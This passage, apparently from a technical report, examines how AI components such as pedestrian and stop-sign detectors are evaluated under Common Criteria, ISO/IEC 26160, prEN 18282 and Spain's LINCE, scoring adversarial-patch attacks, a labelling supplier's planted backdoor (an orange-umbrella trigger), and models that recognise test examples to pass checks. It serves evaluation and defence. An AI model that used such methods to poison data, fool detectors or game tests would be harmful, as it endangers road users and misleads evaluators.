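| Elapsed time | Two weeks: 2 | One month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **6 (basic)** | **18 (moderate)** |

If the first attack succeeds, the car fails at every AVA_VAN level. If only the second succeeds, the car fails at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 but can pass at the three lower levels, with the patch recorded as a residual vulnerability.

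Knowledge accounts for most of the difference. Raising the first attack's time from 2 to 4 points gives a total of 8, and raising its expertise from 3 to 6 gives 9, both of which are still basic. Raising only its knowledge from 0 to 7 gives 13, which is enhanced-basic. Removing the second attack's points for knowledge lowers its total from 18 to 11, which is below the moderate band, but it stays moderate if only its time or expertise is lowered to the first attack's value.

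The evaluator's judgement of how secret the model is can therefore decide the result. If only a few individuals at the carmaker had access to the model, knowledge of it would count as critical and score 11 points. The total would be 22, and the car could pass even at AVA_VAN.4. If the model's weights and the details of its defence were public, the total would be 11 and the car would fail at AVA_VAN.3.

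The second score also shows why the levels need better guidance. Under the EUCC, a product evaluated at AVA_VAN.3 can receive a certificate at the "high" assurance level. Under the proposal, the laboratory should focus on white-box attacks when the risk is high. But the white-box patch scores 18 points, too many to count against the car at AVA_VAN.3. The laboratory could therefore follow the proposal, find a patch that makes the car run a stop sign, and still have to pass the car. To avoid this, the editors could give fewer points for inside knowledge, or authorities could require at least AVA_VAN.4 for autonomous driving.

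### Transfer, copies and partial success

The 7 points for inside knowledge are justified only if an attacker needs that knowledge. Patches designed for one model sometimes work on another, which researchers call transfer. If an expert could design the same patch on a public model within a month, the correct score is 11, because the score is based on the easier route. A laboratory with full access to a model must therefore also try the attack without that access, or it may overestimate how hard the weakness is to exploit.

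Transfer to real cars is far from reliable, as the 2024 tests on commercial cars showed, but an attacker can try many patches. If each independently had the success rate from those tests, 2 in 30, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is 1 − (28/30)²⁰, or about 75%. Testing one patch per working day adds four weeks to the first attacker's two. With up to two months of elapsed time (7 points) and access of several weeks (4 points), the total is 7 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 14, which is moderate. If the attacker tests all 20 patches in one day at a quiet roadside, the total stays at 6. In practice, the outcomes are unlikely to be independent, since one car may resist every patch designed in a certain way while another is vulnerable to most of them. Still, the example shows that a low transfer rate protects a car only if each attempt adds to the attacker's effort.

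Publishing an attack lowers the effort much further, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes for electronic components in cars. The first attacker may need weeks or months to study a component, but later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. On the paper's example scale, public knowledge can change the points for time and expertise by up to 16. The ratings above "very low" are 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so one publication can move an attack past an entire rating.

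Reusing a patch takes even less effort. If the second attacker posts the finished design as an image file, anyone can print it and stick it on a sign within a day. That takes no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so the total falls from 18 to at most 1. The smart-card table deals with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. The same separation would suit trained models, since thousands of cars may run identical weights and one design could work on all of them.

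An attack may also work only some of the time. The proposal does not include success rate among the terms to be added, and the generic table has no row for it. A laboratory could measure it with methods from other standards, such as IEEE's *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023), which provides indicators for performance under ordinary image corruption and under attack. The evaluator would still need a way to convert the rate into points.

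One way is to count the extra attempts as extra time. Suppose the first attacker wants to harm one particular driver, who passes the sign once every working day, and that the passes are independent. To reach a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs *n* passes, where

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ 0.95

If the patch works on 30% of passes (*p* = 0.3), the attacker needs nine working days. With two weeks for the design, the attack takes just under a month, so the elapsed time is worth 4 points and the total rises from 6 to 8. If the patch works on 10% of passes, the attacker needs 29 working days. The attack then takes almost two months, which is worth 7 points and raises the total to 11, rated enhanced-basic. The car could then pass at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2.

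An attacker who doesn't care which car crashes hardly has to wait, because 29 cars of a popular model may pass within a day on a busy road, and the total remains 6. The threat described in the security target therefore matters as much as the measured success rate. If that threat includes harm to any passing driver, a patch that works one time in ten is almost as easy to exploit as one that always works.

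### What AI assistants do to the score

Time and expertise are also the two factors that AI assistants reduce most directly. According to ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems discover 77% of software vulnerabilities in competitive settings. Better systems are already replacing the ones measured, so the figure is more likely to be too low now than too high. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents agents that shorten the work of test attacks on AI models from weeks to hours. One assessment of the language model Llama Scout produced 674 attacks, 85% of which succeeded.

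Neither result involves a patch on a road sign. An agent can send hundreds of prompts to a language model without any physical work, but somebody has to print a patch and drive past it to test it. AI can shorten the programming, the choice of a substitute model and the design of the pattern, but it cannot speed up the road tests. Simulation may replace some of them, but for most patches the time needed for physical tests sets a lower limit on the total time.

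Even with that limit, the effect on the score can be large. Suppose an assistant lets a proficient attacker do in a week what took the expert with full access a month. The points for time fall from 4 to 1 and those for expertise from 6 to 3:

1 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 12

The attack is now enhanced-basic, and a car that had passed at AVA_VAN.3 would fail if the laboratory scored it again. If the assistant is good enough that a layman can carry out the attack, the total is 9 and the car fails at every level. Almost all the remaining points then come from the secrecy of the model, the factor that transfer attacks weaken. The attacker with public code was already at 6 points, so an assistant doesn't change that verdict.

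The existing rules already allow evaluators to take this into account, since they can treat an assistant that anyone can subscribe to like any other readily available attack tool. The rules are less helpful on timing, because an evaluator scores the attack with the assistants available on the day, while a certificate may remain valid for years. A cautious authority could require a margin above the threshold, for example by requiring every attack on a product certified at AVA_VAN.3 to score at least 20 points instead of 14. The developer would have to meet a stricter requirement from the start, but the certificate would be less likely to become misleading when the assistants improve.

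Certifiers have begun to discuss the problem. ICCC's 2026 programme included a panel led by Tiziano Inzerilli, who coordinates Italy's certification body, with Naruki Kai among the speakers. The announcement, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the calculation of attack potential among the parts of an evaluation that AI is changing. It also names data protection, unreliable AI-assisted analysis and evaluators' loss of skills as risks for laboratories. The need to protect data may give attackers an advantage. A laboratory may not be allowed to upload a carmaker's confidential model to an outside AI service, but this restriction would not stop someone who had stolen the model.

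AI could also help laboratories, for instance by sorting the thousands of papers or reproducing a published attack on the product under test. This would remove part of the proposal's original reason for a filter. Evaluators would still need the table to score the attacks that work, and more attacks would probably work if each one took little effort to reproduce.

The abstract of Hidano's talk mentions possible later projects to test the scores on a model TOE. Such a trial could give two laboratories the same detector and the same set of patches and compare their totals, once with AI assistants and once without. If the totals differed by more than four points, the width of the enhanced-basic band, the editors would know that the factor descriptions needed more work before anyone based a certificate on them.

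## ISO/IEC 26160: what evidence a developer must give about a trained model

Before a laboratory attacks a product, the developer hands over documents on how the product works and how it was built. Nobody has yet agreed on what those documents should contain for a trained model. Evaluators hope to agree on this in ISO/IEC 26160, a second draft from the working group behind ISO/IEC 25959.

### What is public

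ISO/IEC has published an abstract of the project but not the draft. According to the abstract, the document will add AI-specific application notes to the assurance requirements in Part 3 of ISO/IEC 15408 and to the evaluator's work units in ISO/IEC 18045. An application note explains how to apply an existing requirement to a certain kind of product without changing the requirement. The document also "considers" functional requirements for AI in an extended class, a group of requirements outside the standard catalogue.

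Voting on the proposal closed in November 2025, and ISO/IEC started the project on 3 February 2026. In March, WG 3 proposed Arnold Abromeit of Germany as editor, with co-editors from the US, South Korea and China. It set deadlines of 12 June for a first working draft and 31 July for comments.

A rival proposal on trustworthy AI, submitted to SC 42 (the ISO/IEC committee for artificial intelligence), had held up the project. WG 3's *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025) reports that the two groups resolved the overlap, and that WG 3 considers functional safety and legal compliance outside its scope. The notes will therefore probably cover attacks that stop a car from detecting a pedestrian, and leave detection failures caused by fog to safety engineers. WG 3 is also studying whether AI fits the current concept of a TOE, and may redefine the term.

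The abstract gives no examples. The analysis below covers what the existing assurance classes would require for a pedestrian detector, and the draft may take a different approach.

### Design documents

The Common Criteria's development class, ADV, requires a specification of the product's interfaces, a description of its design and, from EAL4, the implementation. These requirements work as usual for the program around the model. An evaluator who reads that program might find that it loads any file of weights without checking a signature, which would let an attacker replace the detector.

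Evaluators cannot read a model's design from its weights, so they need some substitute. The developer can at least document the decisions behind the model, such as the network's structure, the error that training was supposed to reduce, and the score above which the detector reports a pedestrian. If the developer raised that threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the detector misses more people, and an evaluator can ask whether that helps an attacker.

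Heat maps can add some evidence of what the model learned. They mark the pixels that contributed most to an output, so a developer can check whether the detector responds to people or to the zebra crossings they tend to stand on. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a 2020 paper by three BSI researchers, describes a model that recognised yield signs by a photographer's tag in the picture. Sorting many heat maps into groups can also reveal a backdoor, because the heat maps of images with the trigger form a separate small cluster. But attackers can alter an image so that the heat map changes completely while the output stays the same, so a clean heat map is less informative than a suspicious one.

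The same researchers recommend using the smallest model that does the job and, where possible, splitting a system into modules small enough to analyse. For a car, the developer could also add a hand-written rule, which an evaluator can read, to brake for any solid object in the lane, whatever the detector's output. The security argument would then depend less on the weights and more on the lidar or radar that finds the object, which attackers can also target.

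### Data sets, labels and training runs

The life-cycle class, ALC, covers version control, the security of the development site, delivery and tools. At EAL4, the developer must keep the product's parts, its implementation and reports of security flaws under version control. EAL5 adds development tools to this list. The list does not include training data by name.

An application note could settle in a sentence whether labelled images count as part of the implementation or as development tools. The developer must control them at EAL4 if they are part of the implementation, but not until EAL5, which makers of ordinary products seldom attempt, if they are development tools. The first reading seems much better because the labels determine behaviour as source code does, so anyone who can change them can change what the detector does.

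*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* proposes protecting the whole record of development with digital signatures and with hashes, short values computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. The record could include the training and test data, every version of the model, the developer's settings, the random starting values, intermediate results, and a reason for each step. A laboratory could then rerun part of the training and compare the result with the saved one.

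Spot checks of this kind are unlikely to catch a single act of tampering. Suppose the developer trains the model with 100 passes through the data and saves the weights after each. If someone tampered with one pass and the laboratory reruns three at random, it has a 3% chance of rerunning the tampered one. Reruns are more likely to expose a developer whose records are generally unreliable.

A signature also doesn't show that data is correct, because a supplier can sign wrong labels. The BSI researchers cite data sets in which up to 30% of the labels were wrong without any attack. Background checks on staff and random checks of labels, which they also recommend, address this separate problem.

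Many developers start from a network that another organisation has trained on general images and adapt it. An attacker who gets hold of such a network can retrain it to insert a backdoor without seeing the original data. The evaluator therefore needs to know where each part came from. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their dependencies, can provide this information. According to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the G7's cybersecurity working group adopted minimum requirements for such lists for AI in May 2026, which the Italian and German agencies had negotiated. Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* reports that the guidance has seven building blocks.

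If a widely used public network is found to contain a backdoor, a carmaker with such a list can quickly find out which of its models use that network. The list would be less useful against a dishonest labelling company, because the entries for the company and the data set would be correct even if the company had falsified labels.

### A trigger planted by a labelling supplier

Suppose a developer sends 500,000 street images to a labelling company, whose staff draw boxes around the million pedestrians in them. One thousand of these pedestrians carry an orange umbrella, and a dishonest employee removes their boxes. The detector trained on these images learns to treat people with orange umbrellas as part of the background, and it misses nearly all of them.

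The developer hashed each image before sending it. The hashes still match because the employee changed only the labels. They would not match if the employee had used a cruder attack and pasted umbrellas into the pictures.

The developer also rechecks a random sample of 2,000 pedestrians. The chance that it contains at least one of the planted omissions is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Honest labellers also make mistakes. If they overlook 2% of pedestrians, the sample contains about 40 accidental omissions and perhaps two planted ones, and a reviewer would have no reason to look more closely at the two involving umbrellas.

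Hiring a second company to label the same images works better. If it also overlooks 2% of pedestrians, independently of the first, the two companies disagree about roughly 40,000 people. About 980 of those people carry an orange umbrella, or 2.4%, compared with 0.1% of all pedestrians. An analyst who sorts the disagreements by what people wear and carry has a good chance of noticing this pattern. However, the developer has to pay for all the labelling twice, and the method fails if both companies use the same subcontractor.

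Ordinary performance tests hardly help. A correctly labelled test set of 20,000 pedestrians would include about 20 with an orange umbrella, so missing all of them would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate. If the same company labelled the test set, the results would be misleading, because these 20 people would have no boxes around them. Ignoring them would count as correct, and detecting them would count as raising false alarms.

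Poisoning is a life-cycle threat because the attack is over before the laboratory receives the product. Only the developer's records can show who handled the labels and whether anybody checked them. Penetration testing is also needed, since records can be incomplete or forged and a backdoor may have arrived in a network bought from a supplier. The two kinds of evidence are much more useful together. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could spend weeks trying hats, prams and flags, while one who has seen the disagreements between the two companies can test an orange umbrella in an afternoon.

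Automatic screening could narrow the search further, but the evidence for it is mixed. The methods that *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* called promising in 2020 search the trained network for examples it has learned as exceptions, and a person then inspects them. These methods offered no guarantee, and an attacker who knew the method might get around it. Researchers have since proposed many detectors, which tend to do best on the kinds of trigger their designers had in mind. Attacks have also improved, and ordinary test results may not reveal a backdoor, as with the spoof detector that Iwamatsu and colleagues poisoned. A laboratory that reports finding no backdoor should therefore list the methods and triggers it tried.

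### Conditions of use

The guidance class, AGD, requires instructions for installing and operating the product securely. For a detector, the most important instruction is where it may be used. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), published as ISO/IEC 24029-2, offers a useful model for this with its concept of a domain. A domain is the set of inputs a network is supposed to handle, and the developer must describe it by clearly defined attributes. The standard's example for face capture specifies faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible.

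Similar conditions for pedestrians could exclude more than a carmaker realises. By the formula used earlier for stop signs, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at 42.5 metres if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. A child one metre tall appears that high only at 25 metres. If the guidance also requires 70% of the body to be visible, it excludes a child who steps out from between two parked cars until most of the child is in the road.

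A passenger cannot check any of this while the car is moving, so the guidance has to address the carmaker, whose software must detect when conditions leave the permitted range and make the car slow down or stop. Such a check also suits the extended class of functional requirements, which could require the detector to signal when an image is too dark or a lens too dirty. BSI's fingerprint profile set a precedent in 2009 by defining its own requirement for spoof detection. A requirement that a model recognise every unfamiliar input would be much harder to test, because the evaluator would again have to decide which unfamiliar inputs to try.

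### What test coverage can mean

From EAL3 upwards, the testing class (ATE) requires the developer to show that the tests cover every security interface in the specification. A pedestrian detector has essentially one interface, which takes an image and returns bounding boxes, so a developer could technically meet the requirement by testing a handful of images.

A developer cannot test every input, because a colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, which allows 2^1,204,224 different images. Covering conditions is more realistic. Suppose the developer distinguishes four kinds of light, four of weather, five distances, three degrees of concealment and five types of clothing, which gives 1,200 combinations. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below about 1% in each combination takes 300 independent pedestrians without a miss, or 360,000 in total.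 Testing only every pair of conditions might take a few dozen combinations, but could overlook a weakness that appears only when darkness, rain and a black coat occur together. Both approaches also leave out any condition nobody thought to list, such as an orange umbrella.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), also known as TR 104 066, lists methods for designing and judging such tests. It describes the test oracle problem, in which testers do not know all the correct outputs in advance. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between outputs. In the standard textbook example, sin *x* must equal sin(*x* + 2π), whatever the value is. Similarly, an object detector given a mirrored street scene should produce mirrored bounding boxes, which testers can check without labelling the scene first. However, a detector that misses the same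 person in both versions still passes.

A neural network is made up of small calculating units called neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of these neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. The idea comes from conventional software, where testers measure how much of the code their tests have run. ETSI also lists finer versions, such as one that divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts the sections reached.

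Neuron coverage is a poor analogue of code coverage. A line of code that has never run may contain an obvious mistake, but a neuron has no correct behaviour of its own. Test images that activate every neuron may include no umbrella, and the backdoor may depend on a combination of neurons that the tests activated only separately. A 2019 paper in ETSI's references found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness. I would treat high coverage as a sign that the tests were varied, and give it no weight in a vulnerability analysis.

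Adversarial testing is more directly relevant, because it searches for inputs that make the model fail. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest techniques, calculates

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*)

where *J* measures the model's error and ∇ₓ*J* is its gradient. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in the direction that increases the error. ETSI rates it as fast but gives it a low rating for the quality of its examples. It rates the Carlini/Wagner attack the other way round, as slow with very good examples. A developer who reports that a detector withstood only the fast method has shown very little.

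When a strong attack fails, the test itself needs checking. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* warns that people have often applied white-box attacks incorrectly, which can make a model look robust when it isn't. ETSI warns that a developer could design a system to recognise known test examples and treat them differently, much as some diesel cars recognised emissions tests. The laboratory should therefore make its own examples. ETSI's methods cover only the trained component, so other tests have to cover the effect on the vehicle's braking.

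### Proofs of robustness

Unlike a search, a proof can show that no successful input exists. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes formal methods, which treat the network as a mathematical function and try to prove a stated property of it. They produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

A very small example shows how a result can be inconclusive. Suppose a detector looks at one pixel, whose brightness *x* is 0.6, and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The detector has two neurons and reports a pedestrian if the score *s* is above zero:

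*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 0.8)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.3)
*s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.1

For *x* between 0.5 and 0.7, *h*₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and *h*₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. A fast method that tracks only these ranges combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂ and gets 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it cannot rule out a miss. But both neurons depend on the same pixel, so these two extremes never occur together. An exact calculation gives *s* = *x* − 0.4, which stays between 0.1 and 0.3. This proves that the attacker cannot hide the pedestrian.

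Exact calculation requires a lot of computation because each neuron of this type can be either zero or active. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though a good solver can exclude most of them early. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such neurons each. Later tools use approximations to handle far larger image networks, usually for very small changes to the image. ISO/IEC sets no maximum size but acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale. By comparison, the ordinary image networks in the BSI researchers' paper have between 60,000 and 135 million weights.

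The property being proved also limits how useful a proof is. Most proofs are local: they apply to one image and a range of changes to it, such as rotation by up to five degrees. A global proof covers all permitted inputs. This is feasible for a collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. A proof that the output is stable also doesn't show that it is correct. If the detector already fails to detect a woman with an orange umbrella, a proof might establish that it will still fail to detect her under any slight change in lighting.

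| Method | What it shows | Size of network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Whether particular attacks succeed on particular images | Any that the tester can run, but slow attacks limit the number of images | Attacks nobody tried, and the effect on the vehicle |
| Neuron coverage | How much of the network the tests activated | Any, given access to its internal values | Whether the outputs were right, and how the model responds to attack |
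| Formal proof | That no change within a stated range alters the output | A few hundred neurons for an exact solver in 2017; much larger with approximations and small changes | Other images, larger changes, and triggers outside the range |

A laboratory would learn the most about the pedestrian detector from adversarial testing. Proofs are better suited to small components, such as a network that calculates braking force from distance and speed.

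### What became of BSI's plan

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), BSI researchers wanted developers to combine measures inside the model with secure data handling, redundant systems and organisational controls, because attackers can adapt to any single defence. They doubted whether anyone would ever be able to certify formally that an arbitrary AI system works correctly. They compared the alternative to a driving test, which enforces a certain standard without guaranteeing that the driver will never make a mistake. For particularly critical uses, they thought the authorities might have to ban systems that cannot be shown to have an acceptable risk.

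BSI also planned to turn such ideas into general criteria. The version presented to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2022), the joint committee for information technology, proposed a common base for all AI applications that others could extend with modules. Two documents, TAISEC and TAISEM, would provide the criteria and the method. Their names resemble those of the European ITSEC criteria and their evaluation manual, ITSEM. A year later, von Twickel (2023), one of the three researchers, told an ENISA conference that BSI was developing criteria, methods and tools for auditing AI and aimed to turn them into standards.

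No standard called TAISEC or TAISEM appears to have followed. The rival proposal on trustworthy AI that delayed ISO/IEC 26160 may have been a version of the plan, but WG 3 did not say who submitted it. BSI has meanwhile published criteria for particular sectors. In January 2025 it submitted a guideline on deriving and testing AI security requirements for cars to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Federal Office for Information Security*. It published catalogues for finance and the federal administration that August, according to the security consultancy usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025).

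In July 2026, BSI returned to a general framework with a draft called the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5, and invited comments until the end of August. usd's *A5* (2026) describes the draft's first part as a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or the application. This module closely resembles the common base in the 2022 plan, although usd does not connect the two.

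But the method differs from a Common Criteria evaluation. A5 follows the international auditing standard ISAE 3000 and C5, BSI's criteria for cloud services. BSI already uses audits for AI in the cloud. According to its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, BSI neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports, and customers must judge the remaining risk themselves. If A5 works the same way, an auditor could confirm that a developer has two companies label its images and investigates their disagreements. That would be good evidence for the life-cycle class, but a laboratory would still have to test the detector with the umbrella.

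## European proposals for evaluating products that contain AI

From December 2027, EU law will require the makers of some AI systems to protect them against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, but it does not specify how laboratories should check this protection. A draft European standard should give some of the detail, and organisations in France and Spain are working on evaluation methods. One of them, the French laboratory CLR Labs, doubts whether evaluators need to attack the trained model.

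### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include those that decide on university admissions or creditworthiness, and safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance.

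The article contains no pass marks. In EU product law, technical standards usually supply such details. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirement.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, or explain what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also regulates whole systems, while most machine-learning research tests models on their own. This difference can matter. In the stop-sign experiments, patterns that often fooled the detector did not make the simulated car miss its stop.

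The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is another problem. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as using robustness for unintentional causes and cybersecurity for deliberate ones. But the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 makes no such distinction, and defines a cyberthreat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm a system or its users. Mud on a robot's camera is therefore a matter of robustness under the AI Act, but arguably a cyberthreat under the Cybersecurity Act. The French agency ANSSI makes the same distinction as the AI Act. It treats failures without an attacker as a safety matter, and deals with them only where they could indirectly affect security.

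Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, if a high-risk system has a certificate from a Cybersecurity Act scheme, such as the Common Criteria-based EUCC, authorities presume that it meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. A Common Criteria certificate could therefore become a way to show compliance with those requirements.

A buyer would still have to check what the certificate covers. The network security company Clavister (2025) announced in March that its latest "AI-powered" software had received an EAL4+ certificate. It later clarified that the AI functions were not part of the security target. The certificate therefore provides no evidence about whether those functions can withstand an attack.

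The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Cars, drones and delivery robots

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Under Article 2(2), almost none of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems in the products listed in Section B of Annex I. Section B covers cars, lorries, motorcycles, tractors and trains, as well as drones that fall under EU aviation law. These products already have their own approval procedures.

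Article 15 can still influence the rules for cars. Articles 107 and 109 amend the EU regulations on type approval and general vehicle safety so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components under those regulations. Carmakers therefore have to comply with the requirements of Article 15 only as far as the Commission puts them into vehicle law. Article 108 amends aviation law in the same way.

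A small pavement delivery robot is usually not a type-approved vehicle and is closer to machinery. Nolte and colleagues list machinery among the products that the AI Act covered directly in 2025. An AI safety component in such a product is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product. Negotiators argued over how to treat machinery when they amended the Act in 2026, so a robot maker has to check the amended text.

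### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* is meant to help developers comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves the ordinary security of networks, servers and software to existing standards.

The draft takes its main threats from the wording of the Act:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which includes tampering with a pre-trained component;
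- adversarial examples and other ways to evade a model;
- confidentiality attacks, such as copying a model or reconstructing its training data;
- model flaws, which are weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation.

For each of these, the draft has separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. For example, a developer could help prevent data poisoning in a robot's pedestrian detector by restricting who can edit the labels, and help detect it by having a second company label the same images. A lidar that stops the robot in front of any obstacle would help control the consequences.

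Some of the definitions matter for robots. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which does not fit a large printed patch in plain view well. But its definition of model evasion includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so the standard still covers the patch. The written signs used to take over a driving model in the CHAI experiments would probably count as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system later processes.

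According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The developer first describes the product's surroundings, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then selects measures and tests them. The clause on adversarial testing covers which attacks are relevant, how to design the tests and how much the attacker knows. The acceptance criteria take up less than a page at the end of the testing chapter, which is enough for general rules but hardly for separate limits like those BIO-iTC sets for fake fingers.

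A developer may also use an alternative if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice. A standard that covers everything from exam software to robots probably needs this flexibility. But two assessors could then disagree about whether the same measure is adequate, much as two evaluators can disagree about an attack potential score.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is still a draft. It reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Lithuania's consultation, for example, ran from 15 May to 14 July. A formal vote comes next, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The EU would then have to list the standard in its Official Journal before developers could benefit from the presumption of conformity.

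### Protecting the assets or attacking the model

Ilyes Azouani of CLR Labs presented a protection profile for products based on machine learning at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome on 1 October 2026. According to the conference abstract, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the profile is modular and does not depend on the type of AI. CLR Labs argues that current evaluation methods concentrate on exploiting the model. It proposes ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing focused on AI-specific assets.

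An asset is anything the product has to protect, and for a trained model the obvious ones are the weights and the training data. In an asset-based evaluation, the evaluator checks where each asset is stored, who can read or change it, and whether an attacker can bypass the protection. Evaluators ask similar questions about the private keys in a vehicle's security module. In a model-based evaluation, the evaluator tries to make the model give wrong outputs, for example by designing adversarial patches.

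CLR Labs takes its assets from the list in a binding annex of prEN 18282. The abstract calls prEN 18282 a harmonised standard, but it does not have that status yet.

The asset-based approach has practical advantages. Laboratories already know how to test access controls, and the results are easy to reproduce because tests such as trying the factory password on a maintenance port have a clear outcome. Some attacks on AI products also require no knowledge of machine learning. For example, an attacker can hide malicious code in a model file that runs when the product loads the file. An experienced penetration tester would check how the product loads its files, but an evaluator who only feeds pictures to the model would miss the malicious code.

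AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, published a non-binding guide to help developers meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The developer identifies the system's assets and the people who deal with them, looks for vulnerabilities in each asset, introduces controls and regularly checks that they work. The guide also lists side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers details of a model from such things as power consumption or response times. Its two worked examples are software that awards public aid and a system that records attendance at work, so a robot maker would have to adapt the method.

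ANSSI's proposal may be broader. In 2025 the agency set up a working group with French evaluation laboratories and other organisations. It presented the proposal with Serma Safety & Security, a French company, in the ICCC talk *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026). The abstract describes generic approaches based on the Common Criteria "with some extensions". These approaches are not tied to particular uses or evaluation levels, and the group wants international approval for them. The abstract does not specify the extensions, so it is unclear how far evaluators would have to attack the model.

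Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) is developing a method for evaluating the security of products with AI, according to the CCN-CERT announcement *El Centro Criptológico Nacional desarrolla una metodología de evaluación de seguridad*. CCN also created LINCE, a cheaper alternative to the Common Criteria.

### Evaluations with a fixed budget

jtsec, a Spanish laboratory, complains that a Common Criteria evaluation takes at least six months even at the lowest levels, while developers may update their software almost daily. LINCE instead limits the evaluator's time in advance. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, describes it as suitable for products in systems of low or medium criticality. A certificate is also one way into the catalogue from which Spanish authorities choose security products.

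CCN first published the method for trial use as *Evaluation Methodology for the National Essential Security Certification (LINCE)* (2018). The Spanish standards body UNE (2021) later turned LINCE into a national standard. A certificate in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2025), refers to version 2.0. The details below come from the 2018 version and may have changed.

An evaluation takes one person 25 working days, spread over at most eight weeks. The evaluator reads the security target, installs the product, checks the guidance, tests the security functions, looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. The developer must provide the security target, the guidance and a test environment, but not records of how it built the product. The penetration tests are black-box. The developer can add a source code review, which takes five more days and gives the evaluator access to the implementation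 of selected functions.

CCN scores finding an attack separately from using it, with almost the same five factors as the Common Criteria but different points. In an example attack on a delivery robot, an expert with confidential information about the model takes three weeks to design an adversarial patch on an ordinary computer and tests it on a robot for a few hours. Anyone with a printer can then use the patch.

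| Factor | Finding the attack | Using it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Sensitive: 5 | None: 0 |
| Access to the product | Less than a day: 2 | Less than half an hour: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **2** |

The total is 18 points. A vulnerability is residual in LINCE only if it scores more than 24, so the robot fails. It would still fail if designing the patch took the expert several months, more than a month of access to a robot and specialised equipment, because the total would be 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 24. Under these rules, an evaluator would almost always have to treat a vulnerability as exploitable if a layman can print and use the patch. This seems right, because the first attacker's hard work does little to protect the robot's owner.

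The evaluator has to find the patch first, however. Suppose that ten of the 25 days are left for patches, that it takes half a day to design, print and try one, and that each patch independently has a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 20 patches works is

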